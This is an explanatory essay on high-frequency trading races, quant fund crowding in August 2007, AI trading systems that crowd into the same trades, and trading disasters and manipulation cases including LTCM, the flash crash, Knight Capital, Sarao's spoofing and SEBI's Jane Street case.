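Ordinary market data leave out failed attempts to trade or cancel, so a race looks like a single trade. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, used the London Stock Exchange's full message records, which include those failed attempts and were obtained by the UK's financial regulator. They analysed 2.2 billion messages about shares in the FTSE 350, an index of the largest UK companies, over 43 trading days in 2015.

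The researchers counted a race when at least two traders tried to trade against or cancel quotes at the same price, some succeeded and some failed, and the second message came too soon after the first to be a reaction to it. The exchange typically took about 150 microseconds (millionths of a second) to answer a message, and the fastest traders needed another 29 microseconds to respond. The researchers based their cutoff on these two delays. It averaged about 200 microseconds, and they capped it at 500.

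By this definition, the average share in the FTSE 100, an index of the hundred largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. If the same number of relevant messages had arrived at random times, fewer than four pairs a day would have come within even 500 microseconds of each other, so almost none of the races were coincidences.

Most often, the winner beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds, while a person takes roughly 200,000 microseconds to react to a flash of light. The margins were so small that in about 4% of races the winner's message reached the exchange after the first loser's but passed through the exchange's computers faster. A FTSE 100 share's races took up about 0.043 seconds of the trading day in total, but accounted for 22% of the day's trading volume.

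The races are too fast for most trading machines, as well as for all people. Six firms accounted for over 80% of both the wins and the losses. They did about 80% of the buying and selling against stale quotes but had posted only 42% of those quotes. Nearly half of the volume in races came from these six firms trading against other firms' quotes, and nearly a third from the six trading against each other. Firms outside the top six tried to cancel in only about 8% of the races that involved their quotes, compared with 35% for the top six. The researchers' best guess is that by the time a slower firm realised its quote was stale, it had already been notified of a trade against it.

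### What the races are worth

The average race was worth slightly more than half a tick (the smallest step by which a price can change), or about £2. In roughly a fifth of races, the winning trade showed a loss one second later. That is still a much better success rate than in most quantitative trading. Aquilina and colleagues cite Robert Mercer, a former co-head of Renaissance, who said the firm was right 50.75% of the time, and the head of the high-frequency trading firm Virtu, who said 51–52% for its trades.

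Each prize is small, but there are so many races that the total is about £60 million a year in UK shares. Aquilina and colleagues extrapolate this to about $5 billion a year for shares worldwide, and to $7 billion for the unusually busy year of 2020. They leave out currencies, futures and bonds. They also assume that race profits elsewhere depend on trading volume and price swings in the same way as in London, although US trading, for example, is spread over many more exchanges.

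The definition of a race matters even more. The time window in the table is the longest gap allowed between the first two competing messages.

| Time window | Share of trading volume in races | Race profits per £1 million traded | Cut in trading costs if races ended | Worldwide race profits, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 microseconds | 10% | £20 | 7% | $2.3 billion |
| Main estimate (about 200 microseconds) | 21% | £42 | 17% | $4.8 billion |
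| 3,000 microseconds | 44% | £74 | 42% | $8.4 billion |

A longer window includes races between slower firms, but it also makes it more likely that the traders were reacting to different news.

Investors who take no part in the races still pay for them, because market makers widen their bid-ask spreads to cover their losses from stale quotes. An investor who traded £1 million of UK shares paid about £320 in spreads. By the main estimate, ending the races would save about £53 of that. A large fund would notice the saving, though a household with a pension hardly would.

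### Why the winners may not keep the money

In Budish's model, firms keep joining the race until their total spending on speed equals the total prize. Suppose the races in a market are worth $100 million a year and competing costs each firm $20 million a year. Five equally fast firms would each win $20 million and break even. A sixth would reduce everyone's winnings to about $17 million, so it stays out. If one firm buys faster equipment, it wins more races until the others buy it too, after which each firm wins the same share as before but has higher costs. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, because every firm has to invest to avoid being sniped, even though they would all save money if none of them did.

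In 2010, Spread Networks invested $300 million in a cable between New York and Chicago that cut the round trip for data from 16 milliseconds to 13. Faster links soon made it obsolete. Companies still spend on faster links. Finance Magnates reported in September 2025 that McKay Brothers had opened one between London and Singapore with a round trip of 137 milliseconds, which the company claims is the fastest available.

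Unlike most published trading patterns, the arbitrage between S&P 500 futures and funds didn't fade between 2005 and 2011, and Budish says its profits looked like a "constant". Firms became faster, but every large price movement still left stale quotes. Competition changed which firms won and how much they spent to win, but the gross profit remained, as in the Grossman–Stiglitz model.

The London data support only part of this theory, because they show how much the races were worth but not what firms spent to win them. The top six firms may keep a good part of their winnings if newcomers can't easily match them. Exchanges also take a share. Budish estimates that US stock exchanges earn more than $1 billion a year from selling fast data feeds and other products that give traders speed.

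### Batch auctions and the case for fast traders

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) want exchanges to replace continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. An exchange would collect orders for a short interval and match them at a single price. The three economists suggested one auction a second in their 2013 draft and ten a second in the published version.

With ten auctions a second, the market maker in the example would usually have tens of milliseconds to cancel the stale offer, which is enough time. A firm that is 0.1 milliseconds faster than its rivals would gain from its speed only if the news arrived during one particular 0.1-millisecond period near the end of each 100-millisecond interval, which is 0.1% of the time. Even then, if several fast firms saw the news, they would have to outbid each other for the shares. One might offer $100.03 and another $100.05, until the price was close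 to $100.06 and little profit was left.

*Latency-Aware Resource Allocation over Heterogeneous Networks* (2026) objects that remedies that reduce the reward for good timing impose an artificial delay on everyone. A delay of a tenth of a second matters little to a pension fund, though it may matter more to a firm that has to trade in several markets at once.

A bigger obstacle is that exchanges have little reason to switch to batch auctions. In a model by Budish, Lee and Shim, the first exchange to adopt them would attract customers and make money. But if its rivals copied it, none of them could charge for speed any more, so they may all prefer to keep the current system. Budish thinks a push from regulators might be enough to get exchanges to switch.

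Defenders of high-frequency trading say it makes markets more efficient and liquid, while critics worry that it makes them unstable (Romero, 2015, *The Need for (Trading) Speed*). The defenders have good evidence, including a 2011 study by Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld which found that algorithmic trading narrowed spreads and made quotes more informative. Aquilina and colleagues agree that the change from human dealers to computers lowered trading costs, but most of the drop seems to have come by the mid-2000s, before races reached their present speed.

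This is a good argument for using computers instead of human dealers, but batch auctions would keep the computers and remove only the races. The auctions might also make markets more stable, since Budish notes that exchange computers developed backlogs during the flash crash of May 2010, a brief plunge in US share prices.

Fast firms also differ in how much they help other traders. Of the top six in London, two posted more of the quotes taken in races than they took themselves, while the other four took five times as much as they posted. *Data-driven measures of high-frequency trading* (2024) measures posting and taking quotes separately. It predicts that more opportunities for latency arbitrage will lead fast traders to take more quotes and post fewer.

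### Evidence since 2015

Newer data show that trading machines now operate on even shorter timescales. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (Maciejewski, 2026) covers more than a year of trading in Nasdaq futures on the Chicago exchange CME. The exchange's computer often processed consecutive transactions less than a microsecond apart. Races are an obvious possible cause, but public data don't include the failed attempts that would confirm them, and Maciejewski leaves the question open.

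Cryptocurrency markets seem to be going through the same process. *A Truckload of Satoshis* (2026) examines a kind of arbitrage that requires a sequence of trades. For one common version on the exchange Binance, the delay between the first and second trades was at first mostly 70–80 milliseconds, but in recent months it was almost always under 10. Profit per sequence fell over the same period, which fits the researchers' hypothesis that competition increased, though they didn't observe it directly.

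None of these studies includes the data on failed messages needed to update the $5 billion estimate, so the best measurement of how much the races are worth still comes from nine weeks of trading in London in 2015.

### Speed and foresight

To win a race, a program must detect a public price change, identify which quotes the change has made stale, judge whether it is large enough to trade on, and send an order. The program needs almost no model of what its opponents believe or will do next, and a far more intelligent rival that is ten microseconds slower will usually lose.

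Speed alone can produce a trading record that looks like skilled forecasting. Some private trading venues, known as dark pools, take their prices from a public exchange and briefly keep using the old price after the public one moves. A fast trader who has already seen the new public price can profit from the old one without predicting anything. According to *Engineered Simultaneity* (2026), one study found that high-frequency traders were on the profitable side of 96–99% of dark-pool trades at such stale prices.

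About 12% of the London races may require a little more insight. In these races, the best price had just moved as it would if a program working through a large investor's order had posted an unusually attractive quote. A fast trader who accepts such a quote is making a simple judgement about the investor's motives, betting that the investor needs to trade and isn't acting on information the rest of the market lacks.

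*Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (2026) finds that the most common gap between events in its market data is about 29 microseconds, nearly all of it taken up by sending messages and by the exchange's processing. That leaves the trading program only a few microseconds to decide, so it has to follow rules worked out in advance. Decisions that depend on anticipating rivals, such as whether to spend $300 million on a cable that a competitor might soon beat, are made over months or years, and at Spread Networks people made them.

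## The August 2007 losses and hidden overlap between models

In the second week of August 2007, several of the most consistently profitable quant funds lost money at the same time, and nothing in the news seemed to explain it. Month-to-date losses soon ranged from about 5% to 30%. One Renaissance fund had lost 8.7%, and a Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30% in a week. Many of these funds aimed to make money whether the market rose or fell, and the US market rose on the first two days of heavy losses.

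The most likely explanation for the August 2007 losses is that separate teams, working in secret, had built models that held many of the same positions, so when one fund sold in a hurry, the others lost money. Khandani and Lo (2007) reached this conclusion in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* without seeing any fund's positions. Lo also proposed the adaptive markets hypothesis.

### A strategy that detects forced selling

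In place of the missing records, Khandani and Lo simulated a simple strategy that researchers had described in 1990. It buys yesterday's losers and bets against yesterday's winners. Each day, its position in a share is

position = −(share's return yesterday − average return yesterday) / N

where N is the number of shares. If the average share rose by 1%, the strategy buys a share that fell by 2% and bets against one that rose by 2%, and the purchase is three times as large as the bet. Across all shares, the purchases and the bets against add up to the same amount, so a general rise or fall in the market roughly cancels out. Funds that work this way are called market-neutral.

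The strategy normally profits because hurried sellers push a price too low and it soon recovers, but it loses when the selling continues. Suppose a fund takes three days to sell a large holding and pushes the price from $100 to $98, then $96, then $94. The strategy buys at $98 and loses 2%, then buys at $96 and loses another 2%. If it buys again at $94, and the selling stops and the price returns to $99, it gains about 5%. We would therefore expect a forced sale to produce a run of losses followed by a sudden large gain.

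That pattern appeared when Khandani and Lo ran the strategy on about 3,600 US shares. The table also shows the effect of leverage. At 2:1, the usual limit for US investors, $100 million of capital supports $100 million of purchases and $100 million of bets against shares. At 8:1, $25 million supports the same positions, so every gain or loss is four times as large relative to the capital.

| Day in August 2007 | S&P 500 | Strategy at 2:1 | Strategy at 8:1 | What $100 becomes at 8:1 |
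|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 | +2.42% | +0.50% | +2.01% | $102.0 |
| Tuesday 7 | +0.62% | −1.16% | −4.64% | $97.3 |
| Wednesday 8 | +1.44% | −2.83% | −11.33% | $86.3 |
| Thursday 9 | −2.95% | −2.86% | −11.43% | $76.4 |
| Friday 10 | +0.04% | +5.92% | +23.67% | $94.5 |

A fund leveraged 8:1 that kept all its positions lost 5.5% over the week. One that halved them on Thursday evening, normally a prudent response to a large loss, lost nearly 15% because it missed half of Friday's rebound.

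The three-day loss was 7.6 standard deviations, based on the strategy's volatility in 2006. If returns followed a bell curve, the chance of a loss that large would be less than one in ten trillion. Goldman's chief financial officer spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Khandani and Lo don't accept this as an excuse. They argue that if something happens that a model treats as practically impossible, either extreme returns are far more common than the model assumes or volatility can jump suddenly.

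The high leverage was partly a result of alpha decay. Competition had reduced the strategy's average daily return, before trading costs, from 0.57% in 1998 to 0.15% in 2006. A fund that used 2:1 leverage in 1998 needed almost 8:1 to earn the same return in 2006. Funds that raised their leverage to maintain their returns became more vulnerable to a few bad days.

### The unwind hypothesis

Khandani and Lo's unwind hypothesis is that a large fund or a bank's trading desk quickly closed out a market-neutral portfolio. It would have sold the shares it owned, pushing their prices down, and bought back the shares it had bet against, pushing theirs up. Because the sales and purchases balanced, the market as a whole would hardly have moved. This would explain why the strategy lost money on 7 and 8 August while the S&P 500 rose.

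Other funds with similar portfolios now lose money on both the shares they own and the shares they have bet against. Some reach their own risk limits, and others get margin calls, which are demands from lenders for more collateral. They too sell the shares they own and buy back those they bet against, which moves prices further and causes the next fund to lose. Khandani and Lo suggest that by Thursday the selling had spread to funds that mostly just owned shares, which may partly explain that day's fall in the S&P 500.

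Prices rebounded on Friday, either because the sellers had finished or because new buyers had noticed how far prices had moved. The rebound is good evidence for the hypothesis, because bad news about the companies would have lowered their prices for longer. The hypothesis also fits the pattern of simulated losses, which were worst among several groups of mid-sized companies. Such a strategy is most practical there, because large companies offer it little profit and the shares of small ones are too hard to trade.

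In a second paper, also called *What happened to the quants in August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2011) looked for traces of the selling in trading volume. They ranked the shares in the S&P 1500, an index of US companies of all sizes, on five characteristics that quant funds commonly use. Three measured how cheap a share was relative to the company's accounts, and two measured the recent momentum of its price and earnings. If funds were unwinding portfolios based on these characteristics, the shares with the highest and lowest ranks should have traded unusually heavily.

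In early August, the ranks explained more than 10% of the differences in trading activity between shares. They had explained less than 5% on every day that year before July. The increase makes it harder to dismiss the simulated losses as a peculiarity of one strategy that Khandani and Lo chose after the event.

### When it began and who sold first

The second paper also used records of about 805 million trades to follow the selling within each day. Khandani and Lo simulated a strategy of buying the shares that had fallen most in the previous five minutes and betting against those that had risen most. This strategy should lose money whenever someone sells a large portfolio faster than other traders can absorb it.

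By this measure, a burst of selling ran from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m. on 1 August, and a longer one ran from the market's opening until 1 p.m. on 6 August. Both began with financial companies. Portfolios of cheap shares had been losing value since the start of July. The daily strategy in the first paper made money on 6 August, so its returns had not revealed the early stages of the selling.

Nobody outside the funds knows who sold first. A firm may have lost money on American subprime mortgages in July, had to count those losses in early August, and raised cash by selling its shares because they were easiest to sell. Khandani and Lo think it is also possible that several quant managers decided to take less risk, without realising how many others held the same positions. They can't tell from their data whether the selling was forced or voluntary.

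In 2007, Khandani and Lo wrote that some people in the industry already knew what had happened. By 2011, they thought that even people directly involved might not have understood the wider situation. The later view seems right, since a fund's own records would show its losses and sales but not whose trades had caused them.

Trading was already becoming more expensive before the crisis, and by 26 July an order of a given size moved prices about 50% more than it had on 2 July. Fast traders who act as unofficial market makers may then have made things worse by withdrawing. Unlike official market makers, hedge funds in this role can stop whenever they like, and Khandani and Lo infer that some of them did after losing money. The paper's summary dates the withdrawal to 8 August, but its detailed analysis dates it to 10 August.

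A trader who started the simple contrarian strategy on 8 or 9 August and held the positions for five days would have made between 8% and 9% at 2:1 leverage, before costs. But the trader would have needed money that no lender could withdraw that week.

### Why sound models failed together

A typical risk model uses past prices to estimate how much each share moves and which shares move together. It treats price movements as external to the fund. In August 2007, the danger came from other funds' positions, their debts and the losses at which they would have to sell. The models included none of this, and past prices held little information about it because no earlier sell-off had involved so many funds with such similar portfolios.

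Khandani and Lo use a deliberately silly strategy to illustrate how overlap between funds can cause losses. Suppose several large funds buy all the US shares with odd-numbered identification codes and bet against all those with even-numbered codes. If one fund closes its positions quickly, all the others lose money, even though the codes have nothing to do with the companies' performance. Such a loss therefore doesn't show whether a strategy's forecasts were good.

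Good forecasts may even increase the danger, because competent researchers with the same data tend to find the same patterns, as Chen and colleagues' search of company accounts showed. Many funds also bought risk software from the same few suppliers, which could lead them to hold similar portfolios. All of a fund's positions depended on its rivals not selling, even if it held hundreds and looked diversified.

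The same strategy was almost unharmed in August 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, which traded mostly in bonds, nearly collapsed. Khandani and Lo say their simulation shows no sign of stress that month, and conclude that by 2007 share-trading funds had become larger, more indebted and more closely tied to other markets. They overstate the contrast slightly, because in their table the strategy loses 1.6% on 31 August 1998 and gains 6.6% the next day, which looks like a smaller version of the August 2007 pattern.

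Funds that knew about the danger might still not have avoided it. If one fund cuts its leverage and the others don't, it earns less in ordinary months and still loses when they sell. Khandani and Lo compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, and the same dilemma keeps trading firms spending on speed. Publishing positions would reveal the overlap but would also let rivals copy a strategy or sell ahead of a fund about to get a margin call. So funds keep their positions secret, and none can see how many others hold the same ones.

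### Measuring crowding

A crowded trade is hard to define because every purchase is also somebody's sale. Volpati, Benzaquen and colleagues (2020), in *Zooming In on Equity Factor Crowding*, looked for crowding in order flow. They worked out what an investor following a standard momentum strategy, which favours stocks that have recently done well, would buy and sell each day. Then they checked whether actual orders for about 1,600 US stocks between 2011 and 2018 tended to go in the same direction.

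When momentum investors should have been buying, more of the trades unexpectedly came from impatient sellers. This is probably because momentum investors are patient. They post offers to buy and wait for someone to accept, so the seller appears to start the trade. A separate database of institutions' orders, which records who wanted to buy regardless of how they did it, showed the expected link.

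The correlation was only about 0.012, but it was much too consistent to be chance. It rose after 2012, which suggests momentum was becoming more crowded. The institutional data, which end in 2014, show no clear trend, and the results for cheap shares and small companies were too noisy to reveal one.

Volpati and colleagues also estimate that the combined price impact of momentum traders had offset nearly all the profit from the standard version of the strategy. They assume that impact grows in proportion to order size, which conflicts with the square-root law, so the exact balance between profit and cost is doubtful.

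Bucci and colleagues found that prices respond to institutions' combined orders, so crowding is expensive even in a calm week. A fund pays more when its rivals are buying the same share. Suppose a fund buys 0.1% of a day's volume in a share with a daily volatility of 2%. Under the square-root law with Y equal to 1, its order alone would move the price by about 0.06%. If other funds are buying another 0.9% on the same signal, the price moves by 0.2%. Nearly all of that movement comes from the other funds' orders, since cancelling the fund's own order would reduce it by only 0.01 percentage points.

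The overlap can matter even if it is small. Bucci and colleagues estimate that the directions of different managers' orders in the same share on the same day have a correlation of about 0.025. If a hundred other managers are trading, each manager has on average two or three extra orders on its side of the market. The effects of unrelated orders cancel out over many days, so a fund can ignore them when it estimates its trading costs, but it will underestimate those costs if it shares a signal with others.

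Crowding is also a convenient excuse for poor results. Volpati and colleagues, who include Bouchaud, write that people often give it as an explanation, although the concept has remained elusive. They found that some other versions of momentum were less crowded and still profitable. Even a fund with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 will, by chance, earn less than cash in about three years out of ten. Poor returns are better evidence of crowding when similar funds lose suddenly and together, the shares they hold trade unusually heavily, and prices rebound once the selling stops.

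Business Insider's review of 2025 mentioned unexplained losses at quant funds. Crowding could have caused them, but by that standard the losses alone aren't enough evidence that it did.

### A forced sale in 2026

Situational Awareness, a hedge fund founded by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, was recently forced to sell investments that people rather than algorithms had chosen. The fund had used borrowed money to bet on companies that supply AI infrastructure and against software companies, and both bets lost money, according to The Next Web's *The man who wrote the AI-boom bible just got margin-called*.

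Fortune (2026) reported that the fund began selling shares after many margin calls during a fall in AI stocks in July, and that the hedge fund firm Citadel bought most of the fund's publicly traded positions. Prices rallied on the news. Sosnick (2026), in *Awareness of a Leveraged Situation*, a commentary for the broker Interactive Brokers, attributed the rally to a forced seller leaving the market. The same explanation would fit the rebound of 10 August 2007.

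Jane Street lost about $15 billion in the same month, as the fund's troubles dragged down share prices, according to a separate report in Fortune (2026). The report doesn't establish how much of the loss came from positions the two firms shared. Still, the episode shows that a forced sale can hurt other investors whether a person or a program chose the portfolio, though such accidents may be more likely if many algorithms learn the same thing.

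### AI systems that make the same trade

Funds that use AI have new ways to become alike. Two rivals may train their models on the same news feed, or use the same outside company's language model to turn news into numbers. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, point out that a fund's risk may then depend on decisions it can't see at other firms. In their simulation of two trading agents, crowding raised the risk that both would suffer large losses at once from 39.2% to 79.3%. Because all the data are artificial, these figures illustrate the danger but don't measure it in real markets.

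Benhamou, Ohana and colleagues (2026), in *Penalize the Common Trade*, give a mathematical reason why AI systems might crowd into a trade even if they know about each other. In their model, N systems see the same signal and each decides how much to invest in it:

what each system chooses = a / (h + L(N + 1))

what would be best for the group = a / (h + 2LN)

Here, a is the expected return before price impact, h is the cost of bearing risk, and L measures how much each unit invested lowers everyone's return, including through losses in a forced sale. If there are ten systems, with a = h = 1 and L = 0.1, each invests 0.476, although 0.333 would be best for the group. As the number of systems grows, their total investment approaches twice the amount that is best for the group.

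The group invests too much because each system ignores the losses that its own orders impose on the others, even though it correctly predicts what they will do and chooses its best response. Farmer's traders compete away most of a pattern's profit for the same reason. Better knowledge of rivals would help a fund estimate its risk, but in this model it wouldn't prevent the overinvestment. Charging each system for its overlap with the others would prevent it, but whoever set the charge would need to know everyone's positions.

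The model also shows how adding identical systems can make a market unstable even if no individual system changes, so a developer who tested one system alone would not see the problem. Suppose each system responds to a 1% price movement by trading enough to move the price 0.08% the other way. With ten systems, a 1% movement is followed by swings of 0.8% and then 0.64%, which die out. With fifteen, the swings are 1.2% and then 1.44%, and they keep growing.

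Benhamou and colleagues tested a remedy on ten exchange-traded funds covering shares, bonds, property and commodities, using 760 weeks of prices from January 2012 to July 2026. Their program started with a momentum strategy and marked down the assets that had recently moved most closely with the rest. The largest fall from a previous peak shrank from 23.6% to 14.1%, while the Sharpe ratio barely changed. But the 95% confidence interval for the improvement runs from −3.3 to 18.4 percentage points, so the remedy may have had no effect.

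Even a clear improvement wouldn't have shown that AI systems were crowding into the same trades, because assets also move together when interest rates change or a recession threatens. Benhamou and colleagues acknowledge this and propose checking investors' regulatory filings and order flows to see whether funds that use AI hold the same assets.

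## Trading accidents and the exploitation of predictable programs

Investigations by regulators and courts have shown what went wrong in several trading disasters. Some of the programs relied on a poor model of the market, and one ran the wrong code. Traders have also made money by feeding false information to other people's programs.

### Long-Term Capital Management

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was a hedge fund whose partners included Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, winners of the 1997 Nobel prize in economics. People made its trades, but they relied on mathematical models to find small mispricings and to judge how much the fund could safely borrow.

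Many of the fund's trades involved bonds. A newly issued US government bond usually costs slightly more than a nearly identical older one because it's easier to sell. Suppose the new bond costs $100 and the old one $99. The fund buys the old bond, bets against the new one, and earns $1 when the prices meet. If it put up only $4 of its own money, that is a 25% gain. But if the gap first widens to $5, the fund has lost its $4, and its lenders may force it to sell even though the prices will almost certainly meet in the end.

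The models were based on data from calm years in which such gaps had stayed small, and they treated similar trades in different countries as largely separate bets. When Russia defaulted on its debt in August 1998, investors everywhere rushed into the assets that were safest and easiest to sell, so the gaps widened at the same time. In September, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York organised a rescue by a group of banks, partly because it feared that a forced sale would damage markets.

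The models also left out LTCM's rivals, which had copied its trades and were trying to get out of them too. John Meriwether, the fund's founder, later said that the trades other firms knew about had caused the damage. He had an interest in blaming rivals, but his explanation is plausible because anyone who knows what a fund must sell can sell first and buy back at a lower price.

A 1999 US government review urged lenders to examine hedge funds' debts more closely, but it set no limit on the funds' borrowing. In August 2007, high leverage and similar positions hurt quant funds in much the same way.

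### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered in little more than half an hour. The crash briefly wiped out almost $1 trillion, according to Markets Media. The two US market regulators traced it to a mutual fund company's program for selling 75,000 E-mini S&P 500 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote the regulators' report and also analyze every account that traded the contract that week.

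The program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. It would therefore sell slowly in a quiet market, which looks cautious, but trading volume is a poor measure of how many people want to buy. If one fast trader sells 100 contracts to a second, who sells them to a third, volume rises by 200 although only the third trader still holds them.

The program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. If it kept to its target share of trading volume, the market was trading roughly 30,000 contracts a minute, five times the average of the previous three days. At that average volume, the program would have taken more than two hours to sell the whole order.

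Kirilenko and colleagues found that much of this activity came from traders who could take on only small positions. The 16 accounts they classed as high-frequency traders bought and sold well over a million contracts that day, but never held more than about 4,000 between them. Slower market makers never held more than 1,500. By 2:45 p.m. in New York, the remaining buy orders totaled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The exchange's computer then paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

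The high-frequency traders' usual pattern of buying and selling didn't change detectably as prices fell, while the market makers' did. But trading that is harmless on a normal day can do damage in a crash. On the three days before the crash, high-frequency traders made about 34% of all sales to waiting buyers, but 55% of those in the last 100 contracts before a price drop. Shortly before the pause on 6 May, they quickly sold about 2,000 contracts while prices fell sharply. Kirilenko and colleagues don't claim that these sales caused the fall.

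The regulators' report drew on an early version of their study, so the two aren't fully independent. Researchers also disagree about how aggressively the big program sold. The data company Nanex argued that the program only posted offers and waited for buyers, but a study by Menkveld and Yueshen found that about half its orders sold immediately at the best available price.

Simpler automatic orders failed too. Many small investors had placed stop-loss orders, which sell a share once its price falls to a chosen level. In a market with hardly any buyers, such an order can sell at almost any price. Within twenty minutes, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 p.m. levels.

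Later that month, the chair of the SEC, the US securities regulator, said the agency was working with exchanges on automatic trading pauses for any share whose price moved too far. The Chicago exchange now has a similar safeguard for futures. According to the broker Interactive Brokers, this safeguard paused trading in share-index contracts several times on 9 April 2025 after news about tariffs.

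### Knight Capital

In November 2010, the SEC also adopted a rule requiring brokers to have controls that stop erroneous orders before they reach the market. Brokers had to comply from July 2011. Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all US share trading, didn't have adequate controls. On 1 August 2012, its order-sending program bought and sold 397 million shares by mistake in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how this happened. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

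The program split customers' orders into smaller ones. An old function called Power Peg did this too, and used a counter to stop when a customer's order was full. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't check whether Power Peg still worked.

In July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange service that was about to open. The new code reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When orders for the new service arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg without a working counter, so it kept sending orders long after the customers' orders were filled. The program made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

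Knight had several chances to prevent or limit the damage. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails containing the error message "Power Peg disabled", but nobody acted on them. Senior staff saw huge positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing linked the limit to the program that sent the orders, and the account ended up with more than 3,000 times that amount. Engineers then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made those servers run Power Peg as well.

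The program made no forecasts, and no rival tricked it. A basic check comparing the orders it sent with the orders it received would have revealed the problem. But the error was large enough to move the market. In 37 of the shares, Knight did more than half of all trading and the price moved by over 10%. Knight had pushed up the prices of shares it was buying and pushed down the prices of shares it was selling, so getting out of the positions was bound to be expensive.

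### Spoofing

Spoofing means placing orders one intends to cancel, so that others misjudge supply or demand. Navinder Sarao, who often traded from his parents' house near London, spoofed the E-mini market for years and pleaded guilty in 2016. The CFTC, the US futures regulator, also brought a case against him. Its *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2016) explains that the spoofing worked because many trading programs compare the number of contracts offered for sale with the number buyers want, and predict that the price will fall if far more are on offer.

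Suppose there are orders to buy 8,000 contracts and to sell 8,000. Sarao has already sold 1,000 contracts and wants to buy them back at a lower price. He adds fake orders to sell 2,000 more, at prices slightly too high for anyone to accept. Trading programs now detect orders to sell 10,000 contracts but to buy only 8,000, so some sell and others lower their bids. If the price falls by one tick, or $12.50 a contract, Sarao buys back his 1,000 contracts, makes $12,500, and cancels the fake orders.

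Sarao hired programmers to automate this. One program placed four to six large sell orders and, whenever the price moved, shifted them within about half a second to keep them from being filled. He switched it on 3,653 times, producing 19,888 orders, only 90 of which sold anything. He made at least $9.7 million this way, or about $2,600 each time he switched it on.

The Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016) describes three other methods. One relied on two exchange rules: orders at the same price trade in order of arrival, and an order goes to the back of the queue if its owner enlarges it. When other orders joined the queue, Sarao's program added one contract to his fake order, so it stayed last. The four methods together earned him at least $12.9 million.

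Half a second is extremely slow compared with speed races, in which the winner is typically microseconds ahead. The other programs were faster, but that didn't protect them because they were reacting to false information. The imbalance between buy and sell orders can be a useful signal, but anyone willing to place and cancel orders can fake it.

Other traders, however, could trade against Sarao's fake orders before he cancelled them. In February 2009, he complained to a programmer that he was "getting hit on my spoofs all the time". He also asked for a way to vary the size of his orders, because others would notice if it never changed. Sarao was adapting to opponents who might learn, and his programs carried out the tactics he chose.

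The court documents don't show exactly how much Sarao moved prices. On average, the price fell by slightly more than one tick while his main program was running, but he chose when to run it and may have picked times when prices were already falling. He used it 14 times on the day of the flash crash, and while it was running, his fake orders made up over 20% of all sell orders. These orders may have made the crash worse, but they are unlikely to have been its main cause, because he used the same program thousands of times without causing a crash.

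Sarao agreed to give up his $12.9 million and pay a further penalty of $25.7 million, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2016). The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 had explicitly outlawed spoofing, and a Chicago jury convicted another trader, Michael Coscia, in 2015. Spoofing can cost other traders much more than the spoofer earns. In another case, a trading firm made $10.5 million from spoofing and caused losses of $32.6 million, according to Mondaq. One side's loss on a futures contract is the other side's gain, so much of the difference probably went to traders who happened to be on the profitable side.

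### The Jane Street case in India

India's securities regulator, SEBI, alleges manipulation through real trades instead of fake orders. In July 2025, it temporarily banned Jane Street from Indian markets, accusing the firm of distorting an index of bank shares on 18 days between January 2023 and March 2025. Options tied to the index expired on each of those days (Kansal (2025), in *Jane Street and the Expiry Day Trap*). The value of an expiring option depends on the level of the index that day, so traders with enough options can profit from moving the index even if they lose money on the shares.

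SEBI says Jane Street bought large amounts of bank shares and related futures in the morning. These trades sometimes made up over 20% of the market's volume in a security, according to ECGI, a corporate governance institute. On 17 January 2024, they totalled 43.7 billion rupees, or about $500 million, according to Punjab Kesari's *Jane Street Group penalised of over Rs 4000 crore by SEBI*. The firm allegedly reversed the purchases later that day. If the morning buying raised the index, options that pay out when it falls would have become cheaper, and the later selling would have made them more valuable. For example, a firm could lose $5 million on the shares but gain $50 million on the options.

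Most funds treat market impact as a cost to minimize, but SEBI alleges that Jane Street moved prices on purpose, misleading options traders who took the index at face value. Ordinary arbitrage can look similar. If shares are cheap compared with options on the same index, a trader may buy the shares and use options to bet against the index. To tell the two apart, one would want to know whether the options position was far larger than the shares could justify, and whether the trades made sense without their effect on the index.

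SEBI put the unlawful gains at $570 million, out of the $4.3 billion Jane Street had made in India in just over two years, according to Fortune (2025). Jane Street disputed the findings but deposited the full amount, and the trading ban lapsed on 21 July 2025. SEBI's *Update on the Jane Street Interim Order* (2025) says the firm still had to refrain from any fraudulent trading.

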